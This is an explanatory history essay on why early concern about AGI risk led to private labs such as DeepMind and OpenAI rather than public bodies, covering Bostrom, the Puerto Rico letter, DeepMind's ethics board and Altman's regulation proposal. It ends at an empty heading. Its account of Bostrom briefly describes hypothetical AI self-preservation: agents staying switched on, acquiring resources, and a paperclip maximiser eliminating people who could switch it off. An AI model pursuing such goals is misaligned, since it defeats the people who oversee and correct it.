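# Why early concern about advanced AI produced private labs rather than public institutions

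## Who was worried about advanced AI in 2014, and what could they have asked for?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. No such system existed in 2014. Programs at the time did narrow tasks such as playing chess, ranking search results or transcribing speech. Two organisations nonetheless made AGI their stated goal. Three founders started the company DeepMind in London in 2010, and a group of technologists launched OpenAI in California in December 2015. Both were private labs, meaning research organisations outside government and the universities.

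Several of the people who founded or funded these labs also thought that AGI could end in catastrophe. Others who shared this fear asked governments to act or paid for university research, but the labs became the main response between 2014 and 2018.

### The argument in *Superintelligence*

The best-known statement of the danger came from Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, took up an idea that the mathematician I. J. Good had published in 1965. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all such work could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". Bostrom added two claims about goals. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very capable system need not have goals that people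 would recognise as good. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with quite different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. In a September interview, *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, Bostrom (2014) gave the example of a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It might eliminate people because they could switch it off and because their bodies contain atoms that could be made into paperclips. If one project pulled far enough ahead of the rest, its system could impose its goals on the whole world. Its builders would therefore have to get the goals right the first time, and Bostrom said that nobody yet knew how.

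Bostrom did not claim that any of this was close. He cited a survey of AI experts in which the median estimate was a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by mid-century, and he stressed that it could come much sooner or much later.

Many informed people were unconvinced. Brundage (2015) collected some of their doubts in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a largely favourable review. Yoshua Bengio, a leading researcher on neural networks, suspected that growing complexity might limit machine intelligence. Katja Grace, a researcher at one of the institutes described below, found little evidence that extra funding reliably speeds up a technology. The economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence consists of many separate skills, which many people improve in many places, so no single project could get far ahead of the others. Hanson's doubt matters most for the choice of institutions.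 If no project can get far ahead, it matters much less who builds advanced AI first, which weakens the case for both a public project and a well-meaning private lab.

Bostrom had less to say about what governments should do. He called the question of whether to stop building AI "somewhat idle", because too many people in too many fields had reasons to keep going. He worried that rival projects would skimp on safety to win a race. According to *Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group summary from March 2015, he thought collaboration between projects would help, and that an international AI project might need almost complete isolation from the outside world. He expected such collaboration to be hard to start while few people saw the need, and suggested beginning with the principle that superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity. According to a reader's 2020 summary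 of *Superintelligence*, he also thought that security interests would give governments reason to nationalise a promising project if they could spot it. Brundage complained that these chapters contained few concrete suggestions, which seems fair, since the book gave readers many technical problems to work on but nothing close to a draft law.

### The institutes, the technologists and the donors

Three small institutes were already working on the problem. The oldest was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which the writer and AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute's Form 990, the yearly public tax return of a US nonprofit, gave its mission from 2000 to 2006 as creating a friendly, self-improving AI. So the idea that people worried about advanced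 AI should build it privately, to make sure it went well, is a decade older than DeepMind.

By 2014 MIRI had turned to the mathematics of keeping such a system safe. It raised about $1.24 million that year, including large gifts from the Thiel Foundation and the technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, according to MIRI's *2014 review* (2015). By March 2015 it had four full-time technical researchers. MIRI left outreach, coalition-building and contact with policymakers mostly to other groups.

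The other two institutes were inside universities. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, at first for a three-year term. Its seed money was a small part of the more than £70 million that the philanthropist James Martin gave the university, according to Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. A Financial Times writer who visited found about a dozen researchers, whose subjects also included meteor strikes and nuclear winter.

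Three people founded the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in 2012: the philosopher Huw Price, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal and a member of the House of Lords. They announced it before they had premises or long-term funding, according to the *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk*. The two university institutes then looked for grants together. Their first application, in January 2013, went to the European Research Council, a public funder, so they had no objection in principle to taking state money.

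The technologists had more money and much larger audiences. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman ran DeepMind, which Google had bought in January 2014. Elon Musk, who ran the rocket company SpaceX and the carmaker Tesla, began warning about AI in public that year. Sam Altman led the start-up investor Y Combinator and would later found OpenAI with Musk and others. Tallinn had ties to nearly all the groups. He co-founded CSER and the Future of Life Institute, a Boston-area nonprofit that began in 2014, and gave money to MIRI and the Oxford institute.

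New donors were arriving too. Musk was about to become one, and the Open Philanthropy Project was studying global catastrophic risks but had not yet decided how much to spend on AI. The project was a joint effort of the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

### The Puerto Rico conference and its open letter

Most of these people met in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. Tallinn, CSER and the Future of Life Institute funded and organised the meeting, according to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). Five of the eleven members of the scientific organising committee worked for companies: DeepMind's three founders, Google's Peter Norvig and Microsoft's Eric Horvitz. Musk, Bostrom and Yudkowsky attended, as did Ilya Sutskever, then at Google and later a co-founder of OpenAI.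 Altman is not listed among the participants.

Almost none of the people worried about advanced AI in 2014 came from government. The biographies in the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) include no serving minister, legislator or regulator. A few participants had previously held public posts, including David Vladeck, a law professor who had run consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission, and Charina Choi of Google, who had worked in the White House science office.

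The programme did cover law. The last morning was devoted to "improving the legal framework for autonomous systems", but the organisers' lead example was lawsuits over driverless cars. They had scheduled the intelligence explosion for the previous afternoon, with Bostrom, Musk, Tallinn and the computer scientist Bart Selman as speakers. The organisers thus tied regulation to products already on their way to market and left catastrophic risk to scientists and technologists. The programme is only partial evidence, though. The organisers kept the press out and barred participants from sharing one another's remarks without permission, so what people said informally about governments is not on record.

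The public result was an open letter. More than 70 researchers had signed it by 11 January 2015, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted over 4,000 signatories a week later. The total eventually passed 8,000. The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* gives the full text, which is four paragraphs long and recommends only "expanded research" to make sure that increasingly capable AI systems are robust and beneficial. The letter does not contain the word "government", and the signatories did not name anyone who should pay for the research, although Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for it that January.

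Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) discussed public policy in a longer attached document, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*, but nearly always as something to study. They asked, for instance, which policies were worth examining and whether anyone could enforce a ban on autonomous weapons. They came closest to a request when they wrote that governments "will need to decide" how to bring in expertise on military and commercial uses, possibly through an expert panel or the Federal Robotics Commission that the law professor Ryan Calo had proposed. For the long-term risk, they wanted a "modest investment" in research, which they compared to buying home insurance even if the house will probably never burn down.

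The letter's drafters were more likely trying to collect as many signatures as possible from working AI researchers than trying to keep the state out. Bengio signed despite his doubts about superintelligence, and so did Yann LeCun, the head of Facebook's AI laboratory. Anyone could support more research into making AI do what people want, but a call for licences or a treaty would very probably have lost some of those names. Signatories could still approach a government separately with a stronger demand.

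The conference and the book changed the field's prospects. Malo (2016), in *2015 in review*, credited them with the surge of interest that let MIRI consider growing faster. The Future of Life Institute held a follow-up conference at Asilomar, California, two years after the first.

### Four requests that are easy to confuse

In 2015, a call for governments to "do something about AI" could have meant at least four things. They differ in cost, in who would have had to act, and in how they would have affected the private labs.

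A government could **regulate AI** by making rules for developers, such as licences, inspections or liability for harm, and setting up or instructing an agency to enforce them. This costs little public money, but it requires legal authority and officials who understand the technology. Regulation leaves the development of AI to others, so one person can consistently found a private lab and lobby for rules to bind it.

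It could **fund AI safety research**, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend and to prevent catastrophic failures, rather than to make the systems more capable. This was the subject of the open letter. Almost anyone can pay for such research, including research councils, foundations, companies and rich individuals. It was also cheap. MIRI operated on little more than a million dollars a year, so one ordinary government grant programme could have transformed the field. A US National Science Foundation grant had already supported work at the edge of the field, Brundage's review of Bostrom's book.

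It could **fund AI research in general**, as governments had done for decades, but most such research makes systems more capable. Bostrom recounted that Japan's Fifth-Generation Computer Systems Project, a well-funded partnership of state and industry launched in the early 1980s, missed its objectives, as did its American and European counterparts. For someone who feared AGI, more funding might keep talented researchers in universities, but it might also bring the danger closer. A government could double its AI budget and announce that it was taking AI seriously without reducing the risk.

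A government, or several together, could also **build AGI publicly**, in a project they funded and controlled. The usual models are the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory. This option would require far more of a state than the other three. Its leaders would have to believe that AGI was possible, pay for the researchers and the compute (processing power and the chips and data centres that supply it), and take responsibility for the result. It is also the only one of the four that would have competed directly with a private lab or replaced it. Some people close to the subject doubted that it could work. A software developer in the reading group on Bostrom's book objected that the best software comes from small expert teams in one office, and that an international project would run late and over budget. That is a single comment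 on a web forum, but its idea of good engineering came from Silicon Valley, where much of the money was.

If officials ignored a plea for regulation, we can infer little about how they would have responded to a proposal for a public AGI laboratory, which they may never have heard. Similarly, a research grant does not show that the state had taken up the question of who should control AGI.

### Private and for-profit are different things

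A public institution, such as a regulator, a national laboratory or CERN, is created, funded and held accountable through government or a treaty. Private organisations are controlled outside government and can be either for-profit or nonprofit. A for-profit company can pay its profits to its owners. A nonprofit can charge fees, hold large sums and pay high salaries, but it has no shareholders and cannot distribute its surplus as dividends. Its own board runs it within the limits of tax and charity law, and voters and legislators have no seat on that board.

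MIRI was a private nonprofit, and DeepMind was a private for-profit company that remained so under Google. (Google was a "public company" only in the sense that anyone could buy its shares.) OpenAI also began as a private nonprofit, though its founders' promise to work for humanity's benefit can make it sound like a public body. The nonprofit form limited who could get rich from OpenAI's work and left control with a small board that the founders chose. In 2019 its leaders added a capped-profit company, which limited investors' returns to a fixed multiple of their investment and left anything above that to the nonprofit. This changed who could profit from OpenAI's work, but OpenAI had never been part of the state.

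| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2010 | Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman found DeepMind in London as a for-profit company |
| 2012 | Rees, Price and Tallinn found CSER at Cambridge |
| January 2014 | Google buys DeepMind |
| July 2014 | Oxford University Press publishes Bostrom's *Superintelligence* |
| January 2015 | Puerto Rico conference and open letter |
| December 2015 | Altman, Musk and others launch OpenAI as a private nonprofit |
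| October 2016 | The White House publishes its report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* |
| January 2017 | Asilomar conference, the sequel to Puerto Rico |
| February 2018 | Musk leaves OpenAI's board |
| March 2019 | OpenAI announces its capped-profit company |
| July 2019 | Microsoft agrees to invest $1 billion in OpenAI |

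## Why was DeepMind a company, and what became of its plans for outside control?

DeepMind was four years old when Bostrom's book appeared, and its founders had already faced the choice that OpenAI's founders would face in 2015. They set up an ordinary company with shareholders and sold it to a much larger one. They then spent years trying to limit the buyer's control over what they might build, but had failed by 2021.

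### The choice of a company in 2010

Hassabis made nearly all of his well-known remarks about 2010 more than a decade later, when DeepMind was already a success. They are better evidence of how he now sees the decision to start a company than of how he made it.

In October 2024, shortly after winning a Nobel Prize, Hassabis recalled that his professors had doubted his plans for AI, especially the idea of pursuing them in the private sector instead of a university. Axios' *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis sees "watershed moment" for AI* (2024) quotes his reply: "I never cared about that." In a Stanford talk that McDowell (2026) published in June, he said that if things had not worked out, he would have found a way to do the same work "in academia or wherever". So he remembers the company as one of several possible means to do the work.

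Neither remark explains why a company was the better means, but the professors' doubts suggest a reason. Research councils award grants on the advice of established academics, and by Hassabis's account these were the sceptics. He told Axios that almost nobody was working on general AI when DeepMind started. A private investor can back an unpopular idea without persuading a panel. This is an inference from what he said later, but it fits how DeepMind raised its money.

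Hassabis explained the choice of London more fully at a public event in April 2026. *Silicon Valley has no monopoly on AI brainpower* (Ahmed, 2026) reports him saying that Britain had talented people whom American companies were overlooking, and that he expected to have the field to himself for four or five years. He also said that the people who make AI should not all come from "20 square miles of the U.S." That is an argument for private labs in more than one country, and it would apply equally well if no government were involved in any of them.

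DeepMind was only partly a response to concern about advanced AI, and the company would probably have existed without that concern. At least one founder, Legg, was openly worried, and in a 2011 interview he ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century. Hassabis talks mostly about science. His 2010 business plan had two steps, to "solve intelligence" and then to use it to solve everything else, by which he says he chiefly meant the big questions of science and medicine. Sebastian Mallaby, whose biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine*, came out in 2026, told the April audience that scientific discovery was Hassabis's primary motivation.

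The notes to a 2020 interview, in Global Player's *Azeem's Picks*, describe DeepMind as combining the energy of a start-up with the "blue sky" creativity of a research lab. For years the company had no product. Its founders had a ten-year plan to create a program with the thinking power of a rodent, and they asked potential recruits whether they wanted to "build brains".

### Early money from the AI-risk circle

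Few British investors wanted to fund DeepMind. Hassabis remembers that Britain had few venture capitalists, and that the plan confused those he approached. The first substantial money came through people who were already talking about superintelligence. In 2010 Legg's contacts got the founders invited to the Singularity Summit, an annual conference run by the institute that later became MIRI. There they met the venture capitalist Peter Thiel. Many people at the event wanted Thiel's attention, so instead of pitching, Hassabis talked to him about the balance between the bishop and the knight in chess. That got him a second meeting, and in early 2011 Thiel's firm, Founders Fund, invested more than $2 million.

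DeepMind nearly ran out of money. At Stanford, Hassabis said that the company had only "a couple of million dollars" in total funding while it tried to get a program to play Pong, the simplest of the 1970s Atari games, using only the pixels. The program went without winning a single point for what felt to him like six months, though it may have been two. The founders were taking no salary, and he wondered whether they had started ten or twenty years too early. Then the program won a point, and soon it was winning whole games.

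Tallinn was another early investor. Musk invested about $8 million in 2013 and has since said he did so to keep an eye on AI's progress.

Thiel and Tallinn backed both DeepMind and MIRI's safety work, so the same small network was funding AI development and efforts to make it safe. An investor worried about AI could defend owning shares in DeepMind, since shareholders hear about progress early and can raise concerns directly with the founders. But a minority shareholder usually cannot stop a sale, and loses that access once the sale goes through.

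### The sale to Google and its conditions

Google has never disclosed what it paid for DeepMind in January 2014, and the commonly cited figure of about $650 million comes from unnamed people who knew about the deal. A regulatory filing from that year shows that Hassabis held 21% of the shares.

Insiders who later spoke to reporters said the founders worried about losing their independence but decided that Google's money would keep DeepMind in business and give them time for science. Hassabis said much the same in a company-sponsored 2024 documentary, where he explained that DeepMind could join Google, stay in London, run independently and do pure research without dealing with products. He turned down a higher offer from Facebook, so price was not the only consideration. That choice came up in his early 2026 interview with Fortune.

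Press reports describe two further conditions, that Google would not use DeepMind's technology for military or intelligence purposes and that it would set up an ethics board. Suleyman pushed hardest for the board, according to a LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby's biography. The founders' bargaining position was strongest in those weeks because they had a rival bidder and had not yet signed. After the sale, they would have to rely on Google's goodwill or threaten to leave to get anything they wanted from it.

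### What the ethics board could do, and who could make it happen

The board may have been powerful on paper. According to press accounts, Google and DeepMind signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement before the sale that gave the board control of any AGI DeepMind built. If so, Google agreed to buy the company without getting full control of its main intended product. But neither party has published the agreement, and DeepMind declined for years to say who sat on the board.

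In practice the board did very little. Accounts describe a single meeting, in 2015, at the headquarters of Musk's company SpaceX. By the end of that year Musk had co-founded a competitor.

If Google had broken the agreement, it is hard to see who could have taken the company to court. DeepMind was a party to the contract, but it would have had to sue its own parent, which could replace its directors. Members of the ethics board could have sued only if the contract gave them that right, and nobody outside the two companies knows whether it did. The public had no standing. No regulator supervised the arrangement, and no statute required Google to honor it.

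The trigger was also a problem. An agreement about AGI takes effect when somebody decides that AGI exists, and people in the field disagree about what would count. Until then the owner would keep deciding whom to hire, how much compute to buy and when to release a system. Those decisions largely determine what kind of AGI a lab builds, and a board that had to wait for AGI would have gained control only after those choices were made, even if everyone had honoured the contract.

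The founders did have informal leverage, because Google had paid a great deal for a small number of researchers who could resign. This probably explains why Google kept talking to them about independence for so long. But such leverage belongs to the researchers personally, and they can use it for whatever they like, including higher pay.

DeepMind tried outside scrutiny again, on a smaller scale, in 2016, when it appointed an Independent Review Panel of public figures to examine its work with British hospitals. The panel published critical reports but had no say over who owned the business, and it closed after Google moved DeepMind's health work into its own health division. The Wire's *The People Who Are Building AI Don't Know What They Are Doing*, a review of Mallaby's book, counts the panel among a series of failed experiments in governing AI.

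The best evidence on the other side is AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which shows that a company can do a great public service. DeepMind used it to predict about 200 million structures and gave them away through the European Bioinformatics Institute, a publicly funded body. Hassabis says that three million researchers now use it, and that keeping it proprietary would have been hugely valuable. He credited Google's executives for agreeing to share it and said he doubted all companies would have made the same decision, so the release depended on the people in charge at the time. AlphaFold also depended on public science, because its first version learned from some 150,000 structures that academic laboratories had worked out over 50 years and put in an open database.

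### The bid for independence, 2015 to 2021

Nearly everything known about DeepMind's attempts to leave Google comes from unnamed insiders. They agree on the outline, and Google has not denied it. A spokesperson said that DeepMind had looked for the best structure to achieve its goals, and that "naturally that evolves over time".

The first attempt came in 2015, when Google reorganised itself under a new parent company, Alphabet. Some of its projects were to become separate companies, as the driverless-car unit Waymo later did, and Hassabis wanted the same for DeepMind. Alphabet's executives, including the finance chief Ruth Porat, refused. They argued that AI was too strategic to let go. They also pointed out that Waymo could expect many customers, while DeepMind's only customer was Google.

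Both objections would get stronger with time. The closer DeepMind came to its goal, the more strategic it would look to Alphabet. It also never found another customer. British filings for the five years to 2024 show that all its revenue came from elsewhere in Alphabet, which also covered its large running costs. In December 2015 DeepMind opened talks with the asset manager BlackRock about using AI for financial trading, which might have brought in outside income, but the project came to nothing.

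Hassabis kept trying, and at a staff retreat in Scotland in 2017 he and other leaders told employees that they planned to break away. They reportedly had in mind a "global interest company". The name resembles Britain's community interest companies, whose assets are legally reserved for the benefit of a community and which a public regulator oversees. DeepMind's version had no such law or regulator behind it. Later proposals included a partial spinout and a legal structure that nonprofit groups use, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021). In Britain, such groups often register as companies limited by guarantee, which have members instead of shareholders.

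A company without shareholders would have been a real improvement on the ethics board because no owner could have overruled its directors, whereas a contract between a parent and its subsidiary depends on the subsidiary's willingness to enforce it. But the founders and Alphabet would presumably have decided between themselves who chose the members and who paid for the research, so the new body would have been independent of Google without being answerable to any public. None of the reported proposals gave a government a seat.

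In October 2017 DeepMind opened a unit called Ethics and Society, with Bostrom as an adviser. It studied the effects of AI but had no control over DeepMind. Suleyman, the board's strongest advocate, announced in December 2019 that he was leaving for a policy job at Google.

Alphabet ended the negotiations in April 2021, and the journalist Parmy Olson first reported this in the Wall Street Journal the next month. *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* describes the tension behind the talks: Google was covering large losses and wanted to make money from the researchers it was paying. Singh adds that an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work from then on, although in 2014 the founders had wanted a board that could restrain Google.

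In April 2023, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group. Alba and Love (2023), in *Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research teams*, described this as an effort to avoid falling behind in the AI race. Hassabis became head of the combined unit, which gave him far more influence over Google's AI than he had ever had, but DeepMind lost what was left of its separation from Google.

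### Would Hassabis have preferred a CERN?

Hassabis has since suggested he would have preferred something more public. In 2024 he told Axios that he would rather AI had "stayed more of a scientific level" but that it had become too popular. The Wire's reviewer lists his dream of a CERN-like collaboration among the plans that failed. In April 2026 he called for more international coordination on safety, while conceding that geopolitics makes this very hard.

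Hassabis may well be sincere in these remarks, but he made them after the commercial race had begun, and what is known of his earlier conduct is at odds with them. When he tells stories about raising money in 2010, he talks about investors and mentions no ministry or research council. At the 2015 meeting with BlackRock, according to notes that one participant read to reporters, he called DeepMind "an Apollo programme", using a government project to describe the ambition of a company that Google owned. Four people told reporters that, around 2019, an OpenAI executive proposed over dinner that if either lab came close to AGI, it should tell the other and the two should work together. Hassabis preferred to carry on alone. He may have had good reasons to distrust a competitor, and a pact between two private labs would have been very different from CERN, but he passed up a chance to pool the work.

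Some people who know him have a simpler explanation, that he believes he is the scientist best placed to develop AI safely. That belief would make him want independence from Google and also make him wary of sharing control with anyone else. The same belief looked dangerous to rivals. In a February 2016 message in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Musk complained of DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Fear of that philosophy had already helped lead to OpenAI's founding.

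At the London event in 2026, someone asked Mallaby whether the world could trust Hassabis with such a large task, a question the ethics board was supposed to make less important. Mallaby said yes, citing more than 30 hours of interviews with Hassabis, conversations with about 100 people around him, and Hassabis's good values.

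## What did worried technologists ask of governments, and what did governments answer?

DeepMind's founders tried to restrain their lab's owner with a private contract. Governments could also restrain AI labs by law, and in March 2015 Sam Altman publicly asked them to. Musk says he raised the subject with President Barack Obama that spring, and he raised it at a meeting of US state governors in 2017. No government made a rule about AGI in those years. Officials had their reasons, but they also received very few requests they could have acted on.

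### Altman's proposal of March 2015

In a February 2015 essay, quoted in the LessWrong post *[Link] YC President Sam Altman*, Altman called it "astonishing" that nobody was making serious efforts against threats from AI and synthetic biology. He then wrote two blog posts on AI alone. The first, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, described superhuman machine intelligence, or SMI, as probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. The argument was close to Bostrom's, whose book Altman recommended.

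The second post was about what to do. Dataconomy's *Y Combinator's Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015) covered it on 6 March. Altman, in *Machine intelligence, part 2*, called on the US government "and all other governments" to regulate the development of SMI, and made five requests:

1. Regulators should look for groups anywhere in the world that were training such a system or already getting significant help from one. Companies working on SMI should periodically show regulators what their systems could do, without having to reveal how.
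2. The law should require safeguards against accidents. Beyond some checkpoint, developers might have to work only on computers cut off from any network, have a person step in before each round of self-improvement, and let outsiders review parts of the code.
3. The first SMI should have to follow certain operating rules. It must not harm humanity, it should detect rival systems without acting against them, and it should otherwise leave the world alone.
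4. Governments should pay for a lot of research and development at groups that complied, especially groups working on safety.
5. Governments should provide a longer-term framework for living alongside SMI, though he saw no need to settle that yet.

He wanted a new agency to do this because he thought the US government had lost the technology industry's trust in the previous couple of years. Edward Snowden had disclosed its mass surveillance programmes less than two years earlier. He expected the rules to work partly through their effect on financing, since most venture capital firms and large companies do not want to break major laws. Some people feared that rules would push development abroad, but he thought American companies' lead was too large for "a little bit of regulation" to undo. He did not ask governments to build SMI themselves, though he thought they would probably outspend any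 private company once they took it seriously.

An agency could have written parts of Altman's proposal into a regulation, since duties to demonstrate capabilities and to keep certain computers off the internet are ordinary kinds of rules. But Altman admitted that nobody knew how to implement the operating rules, and he doubted that the safeguards would stop anything except accidental errors. He expected critics to find the whole proposal too vague and agreed with them, but he meant it to start a conversation.

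Altman had shown drafts of the proposal to several people who were, or would soon be, influential in the field. They included Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, and Luke Muehlhauser, then the head of MIRI. There is no sign that Altman or any of them took the proposal to a legislator or an agency. No government is known to have replied to it, and none was obliged to reply to a blog post.

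### The letter that had to wait for the lab

Altman was also planning an open letter on regulation, which is known only from his emails to Musk. On 25 May 2015, when he first suggested that Y Combinator start an AI project, he wrote that it would obviously "comply with/aggressively support all regulation", according to the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. On 24 June he sent Musk a fuller plan for the lab, in an email that Musk later included in his legal complaint. The Decoder's *A 2015 email from Sam Altman to Elon Musk* reproduces that version, in which the open letter is the last of five numbered points. Altman proposed releasing the letter once the lab was under way, with a message that he had been thinking about what constraints the world needed for safety. He was happy to leave Musk off as a signatory, and he suspected that more people would support the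 letter once it was out. Musk replied that night, "Agree on all."

Since Altman talked about releasing the letter, he probably had at least a draft by June. He also seems to have been short of signatures, which were harder to get for a letter calling for regulation than for the Puerto Rico letter. Waiting may have been sensible.

Altman most likely never published the letter. No published version has come to light, and an appeal for AI regulation from well-known technologists would have attracted at least as much press as his blog post did. Neither man mentions the letter again in the released emails from the following fifteen months. In December 2015 they exchanged drafts of the opening paragraphs of OpenAI's announcement. The drafts promised to benefit humanity and spread the technology widely, but did not mention regulation. However, only some of their emails have been released, through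 a lawsuit and OpenAI's blog posts, so Altman may have had a reason for dropping the letter that those emails do not record.

The delay also changed Altman's position. In June 2015 he was an investor worried about AI. After December he co-chaired an AI developer, and any rules he proposed would have applied to his own lab and to its larger competitors. That might have made him more credible, because he would have been volunteering for restrictions, but it also gave him a stake in the rules.

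### Did Musk warn Obama?

Musk described his White House meeting under oath on 28 April 2026, as the first witness in his lawsuit against Altman, OpenAI and others. According to Kastle FM's *Elon Musk says you can trust him on AI*, he testified that he met Obama one-on-one in 2015 and "spent an hour" on the dangers of AI instead of asking for favours for his companies. According to *Elon Musk Testifies That He Started OpenAI to Prevent a 'Terminator Outcome'*, his lawyer, Steven Molo, told the jury that Musk had lobbied governments to regulate AGI and that they had not acted.

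OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, openly doubted Musk's claim that the meeting was about AI safety. He asked whether anyone else had ever said so, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*, and whether any press reports or White House statements supported the claim, according to *Musk's broader AI safety commitment (or lack thereof) comes up* (2026).

White House records support part of the account. The Barack Obama Presidential Library's *Photographs and Video of Elon Musk (22-16594-F)* lists visits by Musk to the White House on 7 April 2014 and 21 May 2015, and a private dinner with scientific leaders there on 23 March 2015. The photographs include a one-on-one meeting in the Oval Office, and in one Obama is holding the 18–24 May 2015 issue of *Bloomberg Businessweek*, with a picture of Musk as a boy on the cover, according to *Obama Library Releases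 Photos of Elon Musk With Former President* (2023). So the meeting almost certainly took place, probably on 21 May, but the library gives no topic for it.

The private conversation Musk describes cannot have been the February 2015 dinner in San Francisco that reporters have sometimes pointed to, because about a dozen technology figures were at the table, according to Business Insider's *Here's where President Obama dined with Elon Musk and Marc Benioff*. CBS News' *Night On The Town* also covered the dinner at the time.

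Musk is therefore the only source for what he and Obama discussed, but he did not make the story up for the trial. He told it on Joe Rogan's podcast in September 2018 (transcript in The Singju Post), long before he sued anyone over OpenAI. He repeated it in an April 2023 post, quoted by Fortune (2023), saying he had used his only one-on-one meeting with Obama as president "to encourage AI regulation". He plausibly did talk about AI, since he was publicly warning about it at the time of the meeting.

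It is much less clear what Musk asked Obama to do. In 2023 he said that he had encouraged regulation, but on the stand he said, "I really just wanted to warn him about AI." He does not mention an agency, a bill or a particular rule in any of these accounts. All he has said about Obama's reply is that the president "certainly listened". According to Arab News' *Musk testifies at OpenAI trial it's not OK to 'loot a charity'* (2026), Musk also testified that he focused more intently on AI after his meetings with Obama and Google did not address its risks. This presumably means that nothing came of the meetings.

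If the meeting was on 21 May, Altman's first email about starting a lab came four days later. Musk replied within two hours that the idea was "probably worth a conversation". He did not mention Obama, but his reply was only one line long, so the omission is weak evidence.

### The White House report of October 2016

The fullest official answer is *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, which the White House published on 12 October 2016. It came from the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the US government. That May, the council had set up a subcommittee on AI whose members included the Pentagon, the CIA and the National Security Agency. The White House science office then held five public workshops and received 161 responses to a request for comments.

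The officials had heard the argument for catastrophic risk. They described the intelligence explosion, noted that some "influential industry leaders" had drawn attention to such fears, and cited the Puerto Rico conference and a survey of experts that Bostrom co-wrote. But they concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy".

Their first reason was that they thought general AI was at least decades away, which they said was also the consensus among private-sector experts. The report's covering letter called it very unlikely that machines would match people's general intelligence within 20 years. The field's record of predictions gave them grounds for caution. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that computers would outplay people at chess within a decade, but it took 40 years. A review of 95 forecasts made between 1950 and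 2012 found that most predicted general AI about 20 years after the forecast was made.

The evidence for a wait of "decades" was weaker than it sounded. A footnote in the same report cites a review that found technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely better than a coin flip, which counts against confident predictions of either a late or an early arrival. In the survey that Bostrom co-wrote, half the researchers gave at least even odds of human-level AI by 2040, then 24 years away. Anyone who thought such AI might cause human extinction could reasonably take those odds as a reason to start at once.

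Altman's post agreed with the officials that SMI was "probably still decades away", but they disagreed about how early to start preparing. Altman believed that safeguards would need a huge amount of technical research before anyone could require them, while the officials expected to see general AI coming and to adjust.

The officials' second reason was that the right policies for the near and medium term were "almost exactly the same" whether or not the fears were justified. On this view, a government should deal with the security, privacy and safety problems that AI already causes and pay for research into longer-term ones. This is a good argument for research grants and for hiring officials who understand AI, since both are worthwhile either way. It is a much weaker answer to Altman, because only a government that took the danger seriously would make companies demonstrate their most advanced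 systems or keep those systems off the internet.

The officials did agree to monitor progress in AI, and one of the new subcommittee's tasks was to watch for important milestones in government, in industry and abroad. Researchers at the workshops had suggested three kinds of sign that general AI was getting closer. The first was a system that could do broader and less structured work, such as a robot able to do all of a person's routine housecleaning. The second was a single method that replaced several specialised ones. The third was a solution to a specific technical problem such as transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned on one task to another. The officials warned that monitoring would become harder if competition made commercial labs more secretive. Their subcommittee was a coordinating body and had no power to make companies share information.

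For AI in ordinary products, the report recommended starting with existing regulators. Its main examples were self-driving cars and drones, which the highway and aviation agencies already supervised. If new rules threatened to raise costs or slow useful inventions, officials were to look for ways to reduce the burden without making the products less safe. The next official study, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (December 2016), was about jobs.

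A few readers objected at the time. Hibbard (2016), in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, mocked a sentence in the report that compared the promise of AI to advances in mobile computing, and suggested that the first appearance of life on Earth was a better comparison. He suspected that officials were knowingly understating AI's impact to avoid alarming the public. That is less likely because the report's account of the intelligence explosion includes a passage on human extinction, which officials trying to avoid alarm could have left out. They had little time to act on criticism, as the Obama administration ended three months after the report came out.

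Two British parliamentary inquiries concluded that it was too soon for general regulation of AI. In October 2016 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee recommended a standing commission on AI to study the ethical, legal and social questions. In April 2018 a House of Lords select committee said that existing regulators should deal with AI in their own sectors.

### What OpenAI asked of Congress

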